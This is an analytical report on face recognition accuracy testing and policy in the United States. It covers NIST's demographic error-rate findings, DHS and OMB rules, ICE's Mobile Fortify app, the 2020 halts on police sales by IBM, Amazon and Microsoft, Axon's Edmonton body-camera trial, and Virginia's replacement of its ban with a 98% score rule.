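Developers had good reason to care about their rank in NIST's vendor test, because those that did well could advertise it. Parker's paper used NIST's results to advertise the whole industry, citing its findings that the software it tested in 2018 was at least 20 times more accurate than in 2014, and that the best algorithms in 2019 had miss rates of around 0.1%. The test gave developers a common target, but it does not account for all of this improvement, since neural networks were improving throughout the field in those years.

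The test did less to reduce demographic differentials. NIST had given developers of one-to-one algorithms figures on these differentials since 2017, hoping the developers would fix them. Grother and colleagues could say only that this "may have happened in some cases". They thought developers entered mainly to lower their overall miss rates, and planned to report results in a way that would push developers towards equal false positive rates. Similarly, after Gender Shades, Microsoft and Amazon did well on the task auditors had publicised but poorly on guessing age.

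Federal agencies have used high scores to justify their choice of supplier. The *Biometric Technology Report* (2024), from the departments of Homeland Security and Justice and the White House science office, lists "using only algorithms that meet high accuracy in testing" among their safeguards. Some of NIST's best performers supply the FBI and CBP, which is consistent with that policy but does not prove that either agency chose its supplier because of the ranking.

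Federal agencies that gave up a product because of the 2019 findings are harder to find. By April 2023, the Drug Enforcement Administration, the Secret Service and the federal firearms bureau had stopped using Clearview AI, which searches photographs from the internet. Biometric Update's *US needs facial recognition legislation, NIST guidance to protect civil rights* reports these decisions but does not link them to any test result.

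### Have the gaps narrowed?

NIST now publishes error rates for eight groups, men and women from each of four regions of birth. To measure false positives in one-to-many search, it searches for visa-style photographs in a database of border pictures of about 350,000 people. NIST updated its explanation of the results in December 2025, and the algorithms it uses as examples differ widely. For one, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) for East Asian women is about 200 times that for East European women. For another, the rate for West African women is about 19 times that for East European women. For a third, no group's rate is more than three times that for East European women.

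Part of this variation comes from the make-up of the database, which contains 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 East European women and 10,675 West African women. If an algorithm mostly confuses people with others of the same sex and region, a larger group gives it more chances to make a false match. As a rough correction, each ratio can be divided by the group's size relative to the East European group. The ratio for East Asian women then falls from 200 to about 60, and the ratio for West African women rises from 19 to about 50. The two ratios would therefore probably be much closer in a database with equal numbers from each group. For this reason, NIST warns that its FPIR figures do not carry over to other databases.

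NIST also uses two summary measures of inequality that a 2024 international standard requires. One is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. The other is the highest group error rate divided by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. If four groups had false positive rates of 1%, 1%, 1% and 16%, the geometric mean would be 2% and the measure would be 8. Buyers can use these measures to compare algorithms, but they still have to decide how much inequality to accept.

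These figures cannot show whether the gaps have narrowed since 2019. The earlier search test used mugshots labeled by race, while the current one uses different photographs and groups people by region of birth. NIST also declined in 2019 to average across algorithms, because an agency normally uses only one and the average would describe none of them. The figures do show that some of the algorithms developers submit still have very large differentials. As in 2019, a buyer can avoid the largest by choosing carefully.

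### Federal rules on testing

Even if an agency chooses a good algorithm from the leaderboard, its cameras, photographs and staff remain untested. In September 2024 the US Commission on Civil Rights, a federal advisory body, asked NIST to create a protocol for operational testing, which means testing a whole system in the conditions where an agency will use it. The commission suggested the Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) test facility in Maryland as a model, according to Biometric Update. Its chair, Rochelle Garza, said agencies should promptly fix any disparity between groups or suspend use until they had.

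DHS already had such a rule. Its Directive 026-11, issued in September 2023, required the department's science directorate to test face recognition systems before deployment and every three years afterwards. A human examiner had to review every match before officers acted on it, and a match could not be the sole basis for enforcement. In December 2023, the Justice Department adopted an interim policy that required its agencies to assess accuracy across demographic groups. In their joint report a year later, the two departments advised police forces to obtain test results for the exact version they were buying, from tests as close as possible to real use. A British laboratory ran a test of this kind on the algorithm behind the UK's national police database.

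The DHS directive led to published tests. In January 2025 the department reported that face matching at some airports was more than 99% accurate, according to Nextgov's *TSA's facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025). Black volunteers had the lowest success rate, at 98%. These figures measure how often the system correctly matched a traveller to an identity document, but not how often it would confuse two people, which was the error that differed most between groups in NIST's study.

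It is unclear whether the directive is still in force. DHS took the text off its website in February 2025, shortly after the 14th, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes directive on face-recognition and face-capture technologies from website*. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, asked DHS about the directive while examining airport face recognition, but DHS did not clarify whether the rules still applied. In May 2025, the board's staff recommended that DHS restore the directive or issue a similar one. The staff also found that DHS's privacy chief had not carried out a compliance review that the directive required, according to *PCLOB Staff Report Recommends TSA's Facial Recognition Program Remain Voluntary* (2025) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group.

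A DHS spokesperson later said that such removals were not "a change in policy", according to Biometric Update's *Trump administration expands facial recognition while erasing oversight policy*. But Illinois and Chicago allege in a lawsuit that DHS had rescinded the directive by 14 February 2025. The dispute was still open in January 2026, according to Biometric Update's *ICE's expanding use of FRT on minors collides with DHS policy*. An unpublished directive may still bind DHS staff, but outsiders cannot easily hold the department to it.

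Federal agencies must also follow AI rules from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Under President Biden, these rules required impact assessments, real-world testing and independent evaluation before agencies could deploy AI that could affect people's rights or safety, according to New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*. In 2025, OMB replaced them with a memo on "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. DHS put 35 of its law enforcement uses in this category for 2025, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).

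The memo requires minimum safeguards for these systems, but agencies had until April 2026 to meet them, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*. Agencies can also decide that a system OMB presumes to be high-impact is not. The government technology news site FedScoop reported in January 2026 that DHS used this option heavily. An agency that says its officers always make the final decision might argue that the software is not a principal basis for that decision.

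### Face matching on officers' phones

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of DHS, began using a phone app called Mobile Fortify in May 2025. Officers photograph a person in the street, and the app searches government records for the person's identity and immigration status. According to ICE's internal documents, people cannot decline, even if they are US citizens.

ICE's Mobile Fortify app uses NEC's technology, according to DHS's 2025 inventory of AI systems, as reported in Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*. In 2019 NIST said that one of NEC's algorithms was, on many measures, the most accurate it had evaluated, so an agency choosing from NIST's leaderboard could reasonably have picked NEC.

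The public record of testing for the app itself is poor. DHS AI Explorer, an independent site that displays the inventory, lists the app as operational from 20 May 2025 and both its pre-deployment testing and its impact assessment as "in-progress". DHS released the inventory in January 2026, so about eight months after launch ICE had not completed testing that should come before deployment. According to the entry, ICE did not train, test or evaluate the AI models, because CBP owns and operates them. Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee said in their *Mobile Fortify Fact Sheet* that ICE had deployed the app while it was still in beta testing. Trial status would not remove the need for safeguards entirely, because OMB expects agencies to apply them to pilots "where practicable", as FedScoop reported.

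CBP may well have tested the software for its own purposes, such as checking passengers at airports, but those conditions are much easier than Mobile Fortify's. Parker argued in 2020 that false positives stay rare when a system searches only the 250 or so passengers on a flight. Mobile Fortify draws on more than 200 million images, according to an internal DHS privacy document, and Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) gave a much higher figure for the databases behind it. NIST's 2019 search test used 1.6 million mugshots. Some of the best algorithms in that test had roughly the same FPIR whatever the size of the database, and the same may be true of NEC's. To find out, DHS would have to test it with photographs that officers take on phones in the street, against the full set of records.

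How officers treat a match matters as much as its accuracy. Representative Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, said ICE officials had described a match as a "definitive determination" of a person's status that outweighs even a birth certificate. If the directive's rule against relying on a match alone still applies, this practice would break it. EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify* (2025), from campaign groups, made this point and also cited NIST's vendor test. Senators had already asked ICE in September 2025 to stop using the app.

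ICE instead planned to extend face matching to local police. CBP had offered local police a separate app, Mobile Identify, until December 2025. *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reported in June 2026 that ICE intended to give potentially more than a thousand agencies an app that checks a person's immigration status from a photo of their face.

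## Did test results cause the 2020 halts in sales to police?

In June 2020, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft announced within four days of each other that they would limit sales of face recognition. NIST had published its study of demographic differentials six months earlier. *The influential project that sparked the end of IBM's facial recognition program* (Rivero, 2020) traced IBM's exit partly to Gender Shades, but that audit was more than two years old by then. The murder of George Floyd, a Black man, by a white Minneapolis police officer on 25 May was much more recent.

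### Four days in June

Protests against police violence spread across the United States after Floyd's death. Democrats in Congress introduced a police reform bill, the Justice in Policing Act, that would have limited federal use of face recognition and banned it on police body cameras, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon implements a one-year moratorium on police use*. The companies then acted in quick succession:

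- On Monday 8 June, IBM (2020) told the bill's sponsors in a letter that it "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software". Its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, opposed any use of the technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling.
- On Tuesday 9 June, the day of Floyd's funeral, more than 250 Microsoft employees urged their chief executive to end contracts with police, as VentureBeat reported.
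- On Wednesday 10 June, Amazon halted police use of Rekognition for a year. Amazon's *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition* expressed the hope that the pause "might give Congress enough time to implement appropriate rules".
- On Thursday 11 June, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company would not sell face recognition to US police departments "until we have a national law in place grounded in human rights". The Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police* (2020) noted that Smith praised IBM and Amazon for their decisions.

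None of the three companies cited an error rate. IBM came closest to discussing the audits when it called for sellers and users of AI in law enforcement to test it for bias and have those tests "audited and reported". Amazon's two-paragraph statement did not mention bias or the protests, and the company did not say why it acted when it did, according to *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year* (Pisani, 2020).

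### Why then?

The companies had already had several chances to halt sales in response to test results. Gender Shades appeared in February 2018. Later that year the ACLU ran photographs of members of Congress through Rekognition, which wrongly matched 28 of them with police mugshots. The re-audit that included Amazon followed in January 2019, and NIST's study came out that December. In May 2019 Amazon's shareholders voted down a proposal to stop selling face recognition to governments. Andy Jassy, who then ran Amazon Web Services, had said the company would sell it to any government that could legally use it. Microsoft had spent two years asking for regulation, but a Washington state bill that borrowed heavily from its proposals had failed twice.

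Microsoft's and Amazon's gender classifiers had also improved much by October 2019. If the published error rates had driven the companies' decisions, a halt would have made more sense in 2018, when the rates were much higher. The protests, the bill and the employees' petition explain the timing far better. The companies were probably also watching each other, because IBM's exit left Amazon and Microsoft as the only large technology companies still trying to sell face recognition to police and governments.

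IBM's case is different because it began withdrawing before Floyd's death. Rivero found that IBM had removed face detection from its public online service in September 2019, and the company said it had spent months winding down face recognition for existing clients. The letter to Congress announced a decision that IBM had already largely carried out.

Gender Shades may have contributed indirectly to IBM's earlier decision to withdraw its face detection tool. IBM cited the audit when it released its million-face database in January 2019. Two months later, NBC reported that IBM had used the photographs without consent, and six months after that, IBM withdrew the tool. If the scandal was the reason, IBM's attempt to fix the bias contributed more to the withdrawal than the bias itself. However, Rivero's account establishes only the order of events, and IBM did not publicly give the scandal as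 its reason.

### Were the audits necessary?

The audits may explain why technology companies responded to protests mainly about police violence by giving up face recognition in particular. Microsoft's employees had asked for an end to contracts with police, but Smith's promise covered only this technology. The audits had connected face recognition with racial injustice before the protests began, so companies that wanted to respond could give up a product for reasons the public already understood. VentureBeat credited Buolamwini, Gebru and Raji with making lawmakers far more aware of the bias, and the bill that IBM's letter discussed included limits on face recognition.

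There is also a good case that the audits were incidental. Many campaigners would have opposed police face recognition even if it worked perfectly. According to ACLU (2020), the organization's campaign against Amazon began in 2018 with the discovery that the company was selling the technology to police. Gebru herself argued that even perfect face recognition could be misused. IBM's objections to mass surveillance and racial profiling don't depend on error rates either, since a more accurate system would be better at both.

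The terms of the halts support this view. Microsoft made resuming sales depend on a law, and Amazon halted them for one year. A company worried about errors might instead have promised to resume sales when its product met a standard, such as a maximum difference in false match rates between groups. Amazon had still not submitted Rekognition to NIST's vendor test when it announced the moratorium.

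Another, more cynical explanation for the choice of product is that face recognition was cheap to give up. Microsoft had no US police customers for it at the time. Ending every police contract, as the employees wanted, would have cost the company more.

Test results probably mattered, because they turned an objection about privacy into one about race just when companies were under pressure over race. But no single audit seems to have been indispensable. Without Gender Shades, campaigners could still have cited the ACLU's test and NIST's study. Access Now's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition* takes a similar position. It credits Buolamwini and Raji with revealing the bias but attributes Amazon's decision to years of pressure from campaigners and investors.

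Internal records could show more about whether the audits caused the halts. An email from early June 2020 in which an executive proposed halting face recognition because of the audits would be strong evidence that the audits were necessary. A board paper showing that a company compared several police products and halted the one with the least revenue would be evidence against that. The companies have published neither kind of document.

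Comparing companies is of limited help. NEC and Idemia kept selling to police through the same protests. Both had done well in NIST's 2019 study, so perhaps they felt less need to stop, but they also depended far more on government customers than the companies that stopped. Clearview AI, which built its business on police searches, also kept selling to them. A more useful comparison would be a company with a good test record and little police revenue. Microsoft comes close, at least on gender classification, where its fix had worked. It stopped anyway, which suggests that the reputation of face recognition as a whole mattered more than Microsoft's own latest scores.

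### What the companies gave up

The three announcements differed in scope:

| Company | What it halted | What it left open | When the halt would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | "General purpose" face recognition and analysis, for all customers | Support for existing clients; any system IBM did not consider general purpose | No date given |
| Amazon | Police use of Rekognition's face recognition | Use by groups that look for trafficking victims and missing children | After one year |
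| Microsoft | Sales to US police departments | Sales to federal agencies and to police abroad | When a national law was in place |

Microsoft's halt did not cover federal agencies, apparently on purpose. When an interviewer asked Smith for a firm answer about federal law enforcement, he promised only that Microsoft would not supply the technology where it would lead to bias against women and minorities, according to FedScoop. He said no federal law enforcement agency was using it at the time.

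The immediate effect on police was small. IBM had no publicly known face recognition contracts in the United States, though it had done research with the New York Police Department. Of the three companies, only Amazon is known to have had police customers to cut off, such as the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon. None of the companies published its revenue from police, so their exact share of the market is unknown. Campaign groups called Amazon's pause a "public relations stunt" (Thorbecke, 2020, *Advocacy groups call Amazon's 1-year ban on police use of facial recognition*).

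The voluntary halts by a few vendors could not do much, because their competitors already had most of the customers and police forces could easily buy elsewhere. Hundreds of law enforcement agencies around the world use NEC's NeoFace Reveal, according to the Edmonton Police Service's *Facial Recognition*, a page announcing that the Canadian force had bought it to search mugshots. Three forces in Ontario use Idemia's software. In June 2020, Smith warned that if every responsible company left, the market would go to those "not prepared to make a stand". That argument suited a company that wanted Congress to act, but it described the market fairly.

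### The promises since 2020

Congress did not pass a law on police face recognition during Amazon's one-year pause. In May 2021, Amazon extended the pause "until further notice" (The Express Tribune, *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software*, 2021) and gave no public explanation.

Amazon had already narrowed the wording by 26 June 2020, 16 days after the announcement. The announcement referred simply to "police use", but the contract terms cover only police departments' use of the face comparison feature in criminal investigations. They allow police to use it to find missing persons. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* checked archived copies of the terms and found no mention of the moratorium on 24 June.

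This difference mattered in January 2024, when FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool* reported that the FBI was starting to use Rekognition in Project Tyr. The Justice Department said the aim was to find "nudity, weapons, explosives, and other identifying information" in images and videos. That need not involve faces, because Rekognition also identifies objects. But neither the department nor Amazon would say whether the FBI could use face comparison. Amazon denied that it had relaxed the moratorium.

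Amazon has a point, since the contract wording appears to have changed little since late June 2020. But someone who had read only the original announcement could reasonably have thought that the moratorium covered the FBI. The terms that AWS published in May 2026 suggest that it does not. They bar "police departments" from using face comparison in criminal investigations, but set rules for "law enforcement agencies" that use it for the same purpose. These agencies must train their staff, have a person independently examine each identification before acting on it, and tell the public how they use the system. The terms cite an FBI statement as an example of such a disclosure. These rules would have little purpose if the moratorium applied to every agency that investigates crime.

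A former Amazon employee, Charles Forrest, has alleged in a British lawsuit that the company broke its promise by selling Rekognition to UK police. Amazon denies this and says police cannot use the face comparison feature, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition* (2024). Outsiders would struggle to check either claim without Amazon's customer records.

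Microsoft has made its promise a contract term and extended it to newer products. In May 2024 it barred US police departments from doing face recognition with Azure OpenAI, its service that gives businesses access to OpenAI's models. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Bans Police Use of AI Service for Facial Recognition* explained that an earlier version of the change had accidentally banned police from using the service at all.

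Microsoft's 2025 code of conduct for its AI services bars face recognition "by or for a state or local police department in the United States". It also bars police worldwide from using real-time face recognition on mobile cameras, including body cameras, to identify people in uncontrolled settings. This goes further than Smith's original promise, and the code has no provision ending the ban when Congress passes a law. The ban on US police still does not cover federal agencies, although other clauses restrict surveillance without consent and require Microsoft's approval for identifying people by their faces.

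IBM continued to lobby for the police reform bill. It did not define "general purpose" in its letter, so it is unclear whether the withdrawal would stop the company from building a specialised system for a single government customer.

### Axon and the body camera

In 2019, a year before the protests, Axon, the largest supplier of police body cameras in the United States, said it would not sell face matching on its cameras, citing ethical and technical concerns. It was following the advice of an outside AI ethics board it had set up in 2018. In August 2018, its founder and chief executive, Rick Smith, had told investors that the technology was not accurate enough for operational decisions, according to Biometric Update's *Axon CEO says facial recognition not accurate enough for police body cameras*.

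The board had concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify putting it on police cameras. Concerns about accuracy therefore helped hold back a product when there was no national protest movement or imminent federal law. That makes Axon's decision better evidence for the influence of accuracy findings than anything that happened in June 2020. The evidence is still imperfect, because the chief executive already had doubts before the board reported, and because declining to launch a product is easier than withdrawing one that customers depend on.

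Eight members of Axon's ethics board resigned in 2022 over the company's plans for a Taser-armed drone. Barry Friedman, a law professor and former chair of the board, was among them, so he was an outside critic when Axon returned to face recognition in December 2025.

Axon ran its new trial with the police in Edmonton, Alberta. Up to 50 officers wore cameras that compared faces with two watchlists, according to the Daily Herald's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*. One listed 6,341 people police had flagged as, for example, violent or likely to escape, and the other listed 724 people wanted for serious crimes. The cameras captured faces within about four feet, according to Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025). Police ran the trial only in daylight. Officers received no alerts, and trained staff reviewed possible matches later.

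Axon published little evidence that the technology was ready. Rick Smith (2025) wrote in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* that the technology had become "significantly more accurate" and that Axon had continued its laboratory research, but the post contained no error rates. Its only percentages came from opinion polls, such as one in which 78% of American adults thought face recognition could help find missing people. Axon also acknowledged to the Associated Press that distance, lighting and camera angle can reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin. Friedman asked the company to publish its evaluations.

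Face recognition improved a great deal between 2019 and 2025, so the claim is plausible. But NIST's best results come from photographs taken in much better conditions than those on a street in Edmonton in December. Axon did not make the algorithm and at first would not name its supplier, so outsiders could not look up the algorithm's test record. Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* (2026) reports that the supplier was Corsight AI, an Israeli company whose software police in Essex, England, had also used.

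A field trial is a sensible way to test such a system, but this one would need careful design to produce useful numbers. Suppose each comparison had a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, and comparisons were independent. With 7,065 names on the two lists, about seven in every 1,000 people who were not on a list would still match someone. If one in 1,000 people whom officers met was on a list, false matches would outnumber correct ones by about seven to one. Axon said it would set the system to make misidentification extremely unlikely, even if it sometimes missed people. To measure those misses, police would need to know which people on the lists had passed a camera. Too few of them may have passed the 50 officers' cameras in a month for police to estimate a miss rate, let alone compare groups by skin tone.

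Axon described its aim as "very low rates of harmful error" but did not say how low, so it can still decide after seeing the results whether they are good enough. A critical fault also stopped the system from matching faces for a week, and police asked to extend the trial by three weeks into January 2026. Alberta's privacy commissioner said the force had started the trial without the necessary approval, which police disputed. In April 2026 the chair of Edmonton's police commission said the force would report on the trial before taking any further action.

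## Why did some bans on government use give way to rules based on test scores?

The halts of June 2020 were promises by sellers, who could change them. From 2019 to 2021, about two dozen American states and localities passed laws restricting face recognition, according to a Reuters story that Carrier Management published in May 2022. Several of those laws already faced opposition by then. Virginia had just voted to replace its ban on local police use with a law that let police use any state-approved algorithm with a high enough score in NIST's vendor test. The replacement expired on 1 July 2026, and the old ban returned.

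### The bans of 2019 to 2021

No major American city had barred its own agencies from using face recognition until San Francisco did so in 2019 (Mills, 2026, *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced*). Its ordinance gave two main reasons: the technology would make racial injustice worse and threaten people's ability to live without continuous government monitoring. The technology's errors are relevant only to the first reason.

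Accuracy played a larger part in Boston's debate in June 2020. The police commissioner, William Gross, told the city council that he did not want the technology until it was completely accurate. The ban's sponsors objected to racial bias and also feared that face surveillance would discourage people from exercising their civil liberties. Accurate enough software would resolve Gross's objection but not the worry about civil liberties.

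In 2022, the New Orleans police superintendent, Shaun Ferguson, asked the council to repeal a ban that had taken effect the year before. Homicide reports were 67% higher over two years than in the previous two, and Ferguson said that police needed technology to solve these crimes. Ten national organisations urged the council to strengthen the ban, warning that faulty identifications could lead to wrongful arrests.

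| Place | What the law restricted | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 2019 | Use by city government | Mills still listed it among the local bans in October 2026 |
| California, 2019 | Police use on body cameras and other mobile devices | Expired at the start of 2023 |
| Boston, 2020 | Use by city government | Mills still listed it in October 2026 |
| Vermont, 2020 | Police use | Legislature added an exemption for child sexual exploitation cases in 2021 |
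| New Orleans, in effect from 2021 | Police use | Council loosened it in 2022 for investigations of violent crime |
| Virginia, in effect from July 2021 | Use by local and campus police | Replaced in July 2022, back since July 2026 |

Most of these changes had causes other than better test scores. California's senators had written an expiry date into the law in 2019, and the ACLU's attempt to make the ban permanent faced police resistance and news reports about shoplifting. Vermont's legislators discovered that their ban also covered software for analysing devices seized in child exploitation cases, according to the Security Industry Association's *Virginia's New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022). Only Virginia wrote a test score into the law that replaced its ban.

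### How Virginia changed its mind

The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to amend the Code of Virginia* (2021) barred local and campus police from buying or using face recognition, starting 1 July 2021, unless a statute expressly authorised it. Any such statute had to keep the system under the exclusive control of the police department and require a warrant to access its data. The act exempted airports and did not cover the Virginia State Police. It contained no error rate and no provision for lifting the ban once the software improved.

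Vendors had little say in 2021. The association, whose members sell face recognition, complained that the ban had passed quickly and with little review during the pandemic. Scott Surovell, the state senator who sponsored the replacement, told Reuters that company lobbyists came prepared the following year. Lashrecse Aird, who had led the campaign for the ban as a state delegate, thought the companies wanted a model law they could use to defeat bans across the country. She called the new law progress but added, "I don't know."

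Supporters of the change talked mostly about crime, citing a serial murderer known as the "shopping cart killer" and a murder at a cash machine in Falls Church. Christian Quinn, a retired police major, told a committee that police in Northern Virginia had used the software in thousands of cases with "no misidentifications or negative outcomes". His claim is hard to assess without case records, because police who follow a wrong lead don't always find out that it was wrong. Quinn also described a search that had helped clear a man who was already in jail.

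Opponents responded by citing the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit. Marcia Price, a Democratic delegate, told the House that when Williams denied the theft, an officer replied, "Well, the computer said you did" (Insurance Journal, 2022). But the ban left the State Police free to use the technology, which gave the bill's supporters a good argument. Jay Leftwich, who sponsored the bill in the House, asked members whether they wanted the State Police to use it "with guardrails or not". The bill passed with the votes of 54 delegates and 27 senators. Its supporters came from both parties and included every senator in the Legislative Black Caucus.

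Reuters reported that improved accuracy had eased lawmakers' reservations, citing NIST's research and tests by the Department of Homeland Security that found little variation by skin tone or gender. But the department published those tests in April 2022, after Virginia's legislature had first passed the bill on 10 March. They could have influenced only the last stage, when the legislature reconvened and completed the law on 27 April. That same month, the General Services Administration, which oversees federal contractors, reported that major products had disproportionately failed to match African Americans.

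The governor signed the ban on 7 April 2021, eleven months before the legislature first passed the bill to replace it. NIST had reported very low miss rates for the best algorithms in 2019, so the legislators who passed the ban could already have known about them. Crime, lobbying and the gap in the law on State Police explain the timing better than the accuracy figures do. The figures probably still helped by giving legislators who had supported the ban a respectable reason to vote for its replacement.

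### What a score of 98% leaves out

The Virginia General Assembly's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* (2022) allowed police to use face recognition for 14 purposes, such as identifying a suspect, a witness or a missing person. The state's purchasing division could approve only algorithms that NIST had evaluated. Approval required "at least 98 percent true positives within one or more datasets" relevant to the algorithm's use, and "minimal performance variations" by race, skin tone, ethnicity or gender.

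Police looking for suspects care about the true positive rate, but the act set no limit on false positives, which can lead to wrongful arrests like Williams's. A vendor can also raise the true positive rate by lowering the face-match threshold. The imaginary system in this report's first table would pass Virginia's test at the lower threshold, despite its many false matches for group B. It would fail at the higher threshold, which removed about four-fifths of all false matches but found fewer of the right people.

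Suppose the state compares two algorithms, X and Y, on two groups of people. Both algorithms find 98% of the people in each group who are in a database. When a person is not in the database, X returns a false match 0.1% of the time for both groups. Y has the same rate for group 1, but its rate for group 2 is 5%, 50 times as high. A police force runs 1,000 searches for each group, but only 100 of the people it is looking for in each group have a photograph in the database. For simplicity, each search returns one person or nobody.

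| Per 1,000 searches | X, either group | Y, group 1 | Y, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| False matches | 0.9 | 0.9 | 45 |
| Share of matches that are wrong | 0.9% | 0.9% | 31% |

X and Y get the same score and both pass, but almost a third of the matches Y returns for people in group 2 identify the wrong person.

The requirement for "minimal" variation might exclude Y, depending on how an official reads it. If performance means true positives, Y performs equally well on both groups. If it includes false positives, the official still has to choose a measure. Y's vendor could say its false positive rates differ by 4.9 percentage points, and a critic could say they differ by a factor of fifty. On NIST's geometric-mean measure of inequality, X scores 1 and Y about 7. The legislature could have avoided the argument by naming a measure and setting a maximum value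 for it.

The Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026), which the council wrote to train prosecutors and police, misstates the rule as requiring 98% true positives "across all demographic groups". The act applies the figure to a whole dataset. A requirement for each group would be stricter, but Y would still meet it.

The required 98% was also not a demanding score, since the best algorithms had done far better by 2019. The rule could keep out poor products, but it gave the leading vendors no reason to improve.

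### Datasets, versions and people

The act required a good score on only "one or more" relevant datasets and did not specify who would choose them. If vendors choose, they will offer their best results. An algorithm that scores 99% on well-lit mugshots and 90% on webcam pictures can pass on the mugshots, even if most of the pictures police have are like the webcam ones. Each dataset NIST adds gives the vendor another chance to pass.

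Virginia's officials may have noticed the problem, because they asked for more than the act did. The Virginia Department of General Services' *DPS Directive* (2025) stated that every approved algorithm had reached 98% on at least five of NIST's one-to-one datasets or three of its one-to-many datasets. The state kept the list of approved algorithms, which included products from Clearview AI, Corsight AI and Idemia.

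This was a real improvement, but it left weaknesses. An algorithm could qualify on one-to-one tests alone, although police investigations normally use one-to-many searches. For one-to-many searches, the state relied on NIST's figures for how often the right person came first in the list when the software applied no threshold. Those figures don't measure false positives. NIST calculates its one-to-one scores at a fixed overall false match rate, but an overall rate can hide a large gap between groups. The directive also repeated the word "minimal" without giving a figure for it.

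Approval also applied to a particular version of an algorithm, and the directive told police to confirm with their vendor that they were running the approved one. This may be difficult, because the State Police had a product whose supplier updated the algorithm automatically during routine maintenance. A force using such a product could move from an approved version to an untested one without anyone deciding to.

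Most importantly, the score measures only the software, while an arrest also depends on how people use it. In Williams's case, investigators searched with grainy footage from a shop camera and then trusted the result. Os Keyes, a researcher at the University of Washington, compared checking the algorithm to "trying to solve police brutality by checking the gun isn't racist". The directive partly acknowledged this, stating that fair outcomes also depend on trained examiners and sound investigative practice.

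The 2022 act did have rules for the people involved. The State Police had to write a model policy that required training and a check by a second examiner. Officers could not use a match in an affidavit to obtain a search or arrest warrant, though a defendant could use a match as evidence of innocence. An operator who ran an unauthorised search committed a misdemeanour. These rules probably protected people against wrongful arrest better than the 98% score did, but keeping matches out of affidavits may also have kept some judges from learning that the software produced the lead.

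Nobody had to test whether this procedure worked. Washington State's law, by contrast, requires agencies to run their own tests "in operational conditions" before they use a system. Such a test could show how often examiners accept a wrong candidate.

### A rule that almost nobody used

The legislature required police chiefs to publish data every April on their searches, the algorithms they used and the demographics of the people they searched for. The state's criminal justice department then had to analyse the data and recommend improvements by November 2025, eight months before the act was due to expire.

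The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025) found that no department had reported using the technology in 2023 or 2024. The State Police had the software but reported no searches, and gave it up in March 2024. Because there were no figures to analyse, the review made no recommendations, including on demographic differences.

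The paper's follow-up survey of 199 local and campus police departments got 154 usable replies. Only three departments said they had used face recognition in those two years, either directly or through another agency. Two had left it out of their reports to protect continuing investigations, as the act allowed, so they published nothing about it that outsiders could check. The third had broken the reporting rule by accident because it did not know that it had to report.

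The 98% rule does not seem to have deterred the other departments. Of the 151 that had not used the technology, 132 had never considered it. Asked why, those 132 departments cited money 67 times and staffing 37 times, and 57 had never thought of it. They cited difficulty with the state's policy or reporting requirements only eight times. One chief complained that the law was a "moving target" and declined to spend taxpayers' money on it.

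This is hard to reconcile with the association's claim in 2022 that the ban had taken away tools critical to solving crimes. A few large departments may have done most of the searching that Quinn described, but the survey counted all departments equally, regardless of size, and some of the large ones may not have replied. The survey also excluded sheriffs' offices. Still, if thousands of investigations had needed the software, more than three departments should have gone back to it.

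With such low use, Virginia's experience is also too limited to show whether a score-based rule prevents harm. No public record shows that the rule prevented a wrongful arrest or kept a dangerous product from a police force.

The law eventually expired. The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty*, as printed on 17 July 2026, again bars campus police from buying or using face recognition without express authorisation. The same act and expiry clause governed local police, and the council's list of new laws from the 2026 session includes no renewal. The rules for the State Police also expired, under the Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses*. Because the 2021 ban never covered that force, it returned to the position Surovell described in 2022 as "wide open, except for the Constitution". No test result brought the ban back, and the review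 that might have informed the decision had no data.

### Does a ban weaken as accuracy improves?

A legislator who bans a technology because it makes too many mistakes implies that a more accurate version would be acceptable. Vendors can then improve their product, or point to a rival that was already more accurate, and ask for the ban to end. NIST's 2019 study made that case easier to argue, because some of the search algorithms it tested had no detectable difference in false positives between groups. Boston's police commissioner had already more or less accepted that better accuracy would make the technology acceptable.

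Many opponents reply that errors were never their main objection, and that a more accurate system lets police follow more people with less effort. When the ACLU endorsed an earlier version of a federal moratorium, it objected both to inaccuracy against people of colour and to "constant surveillance". Critics of Virginia's replacement law also made both arguments. *Virginia's Facial Recognition Technology Bill Gives Local Law Enforcement Too Much Leeway* argued that the bill would discourage free expression and affect people of colour unequally, and that it was too broad because it allowed searches on reasonable suspicion of any crime.

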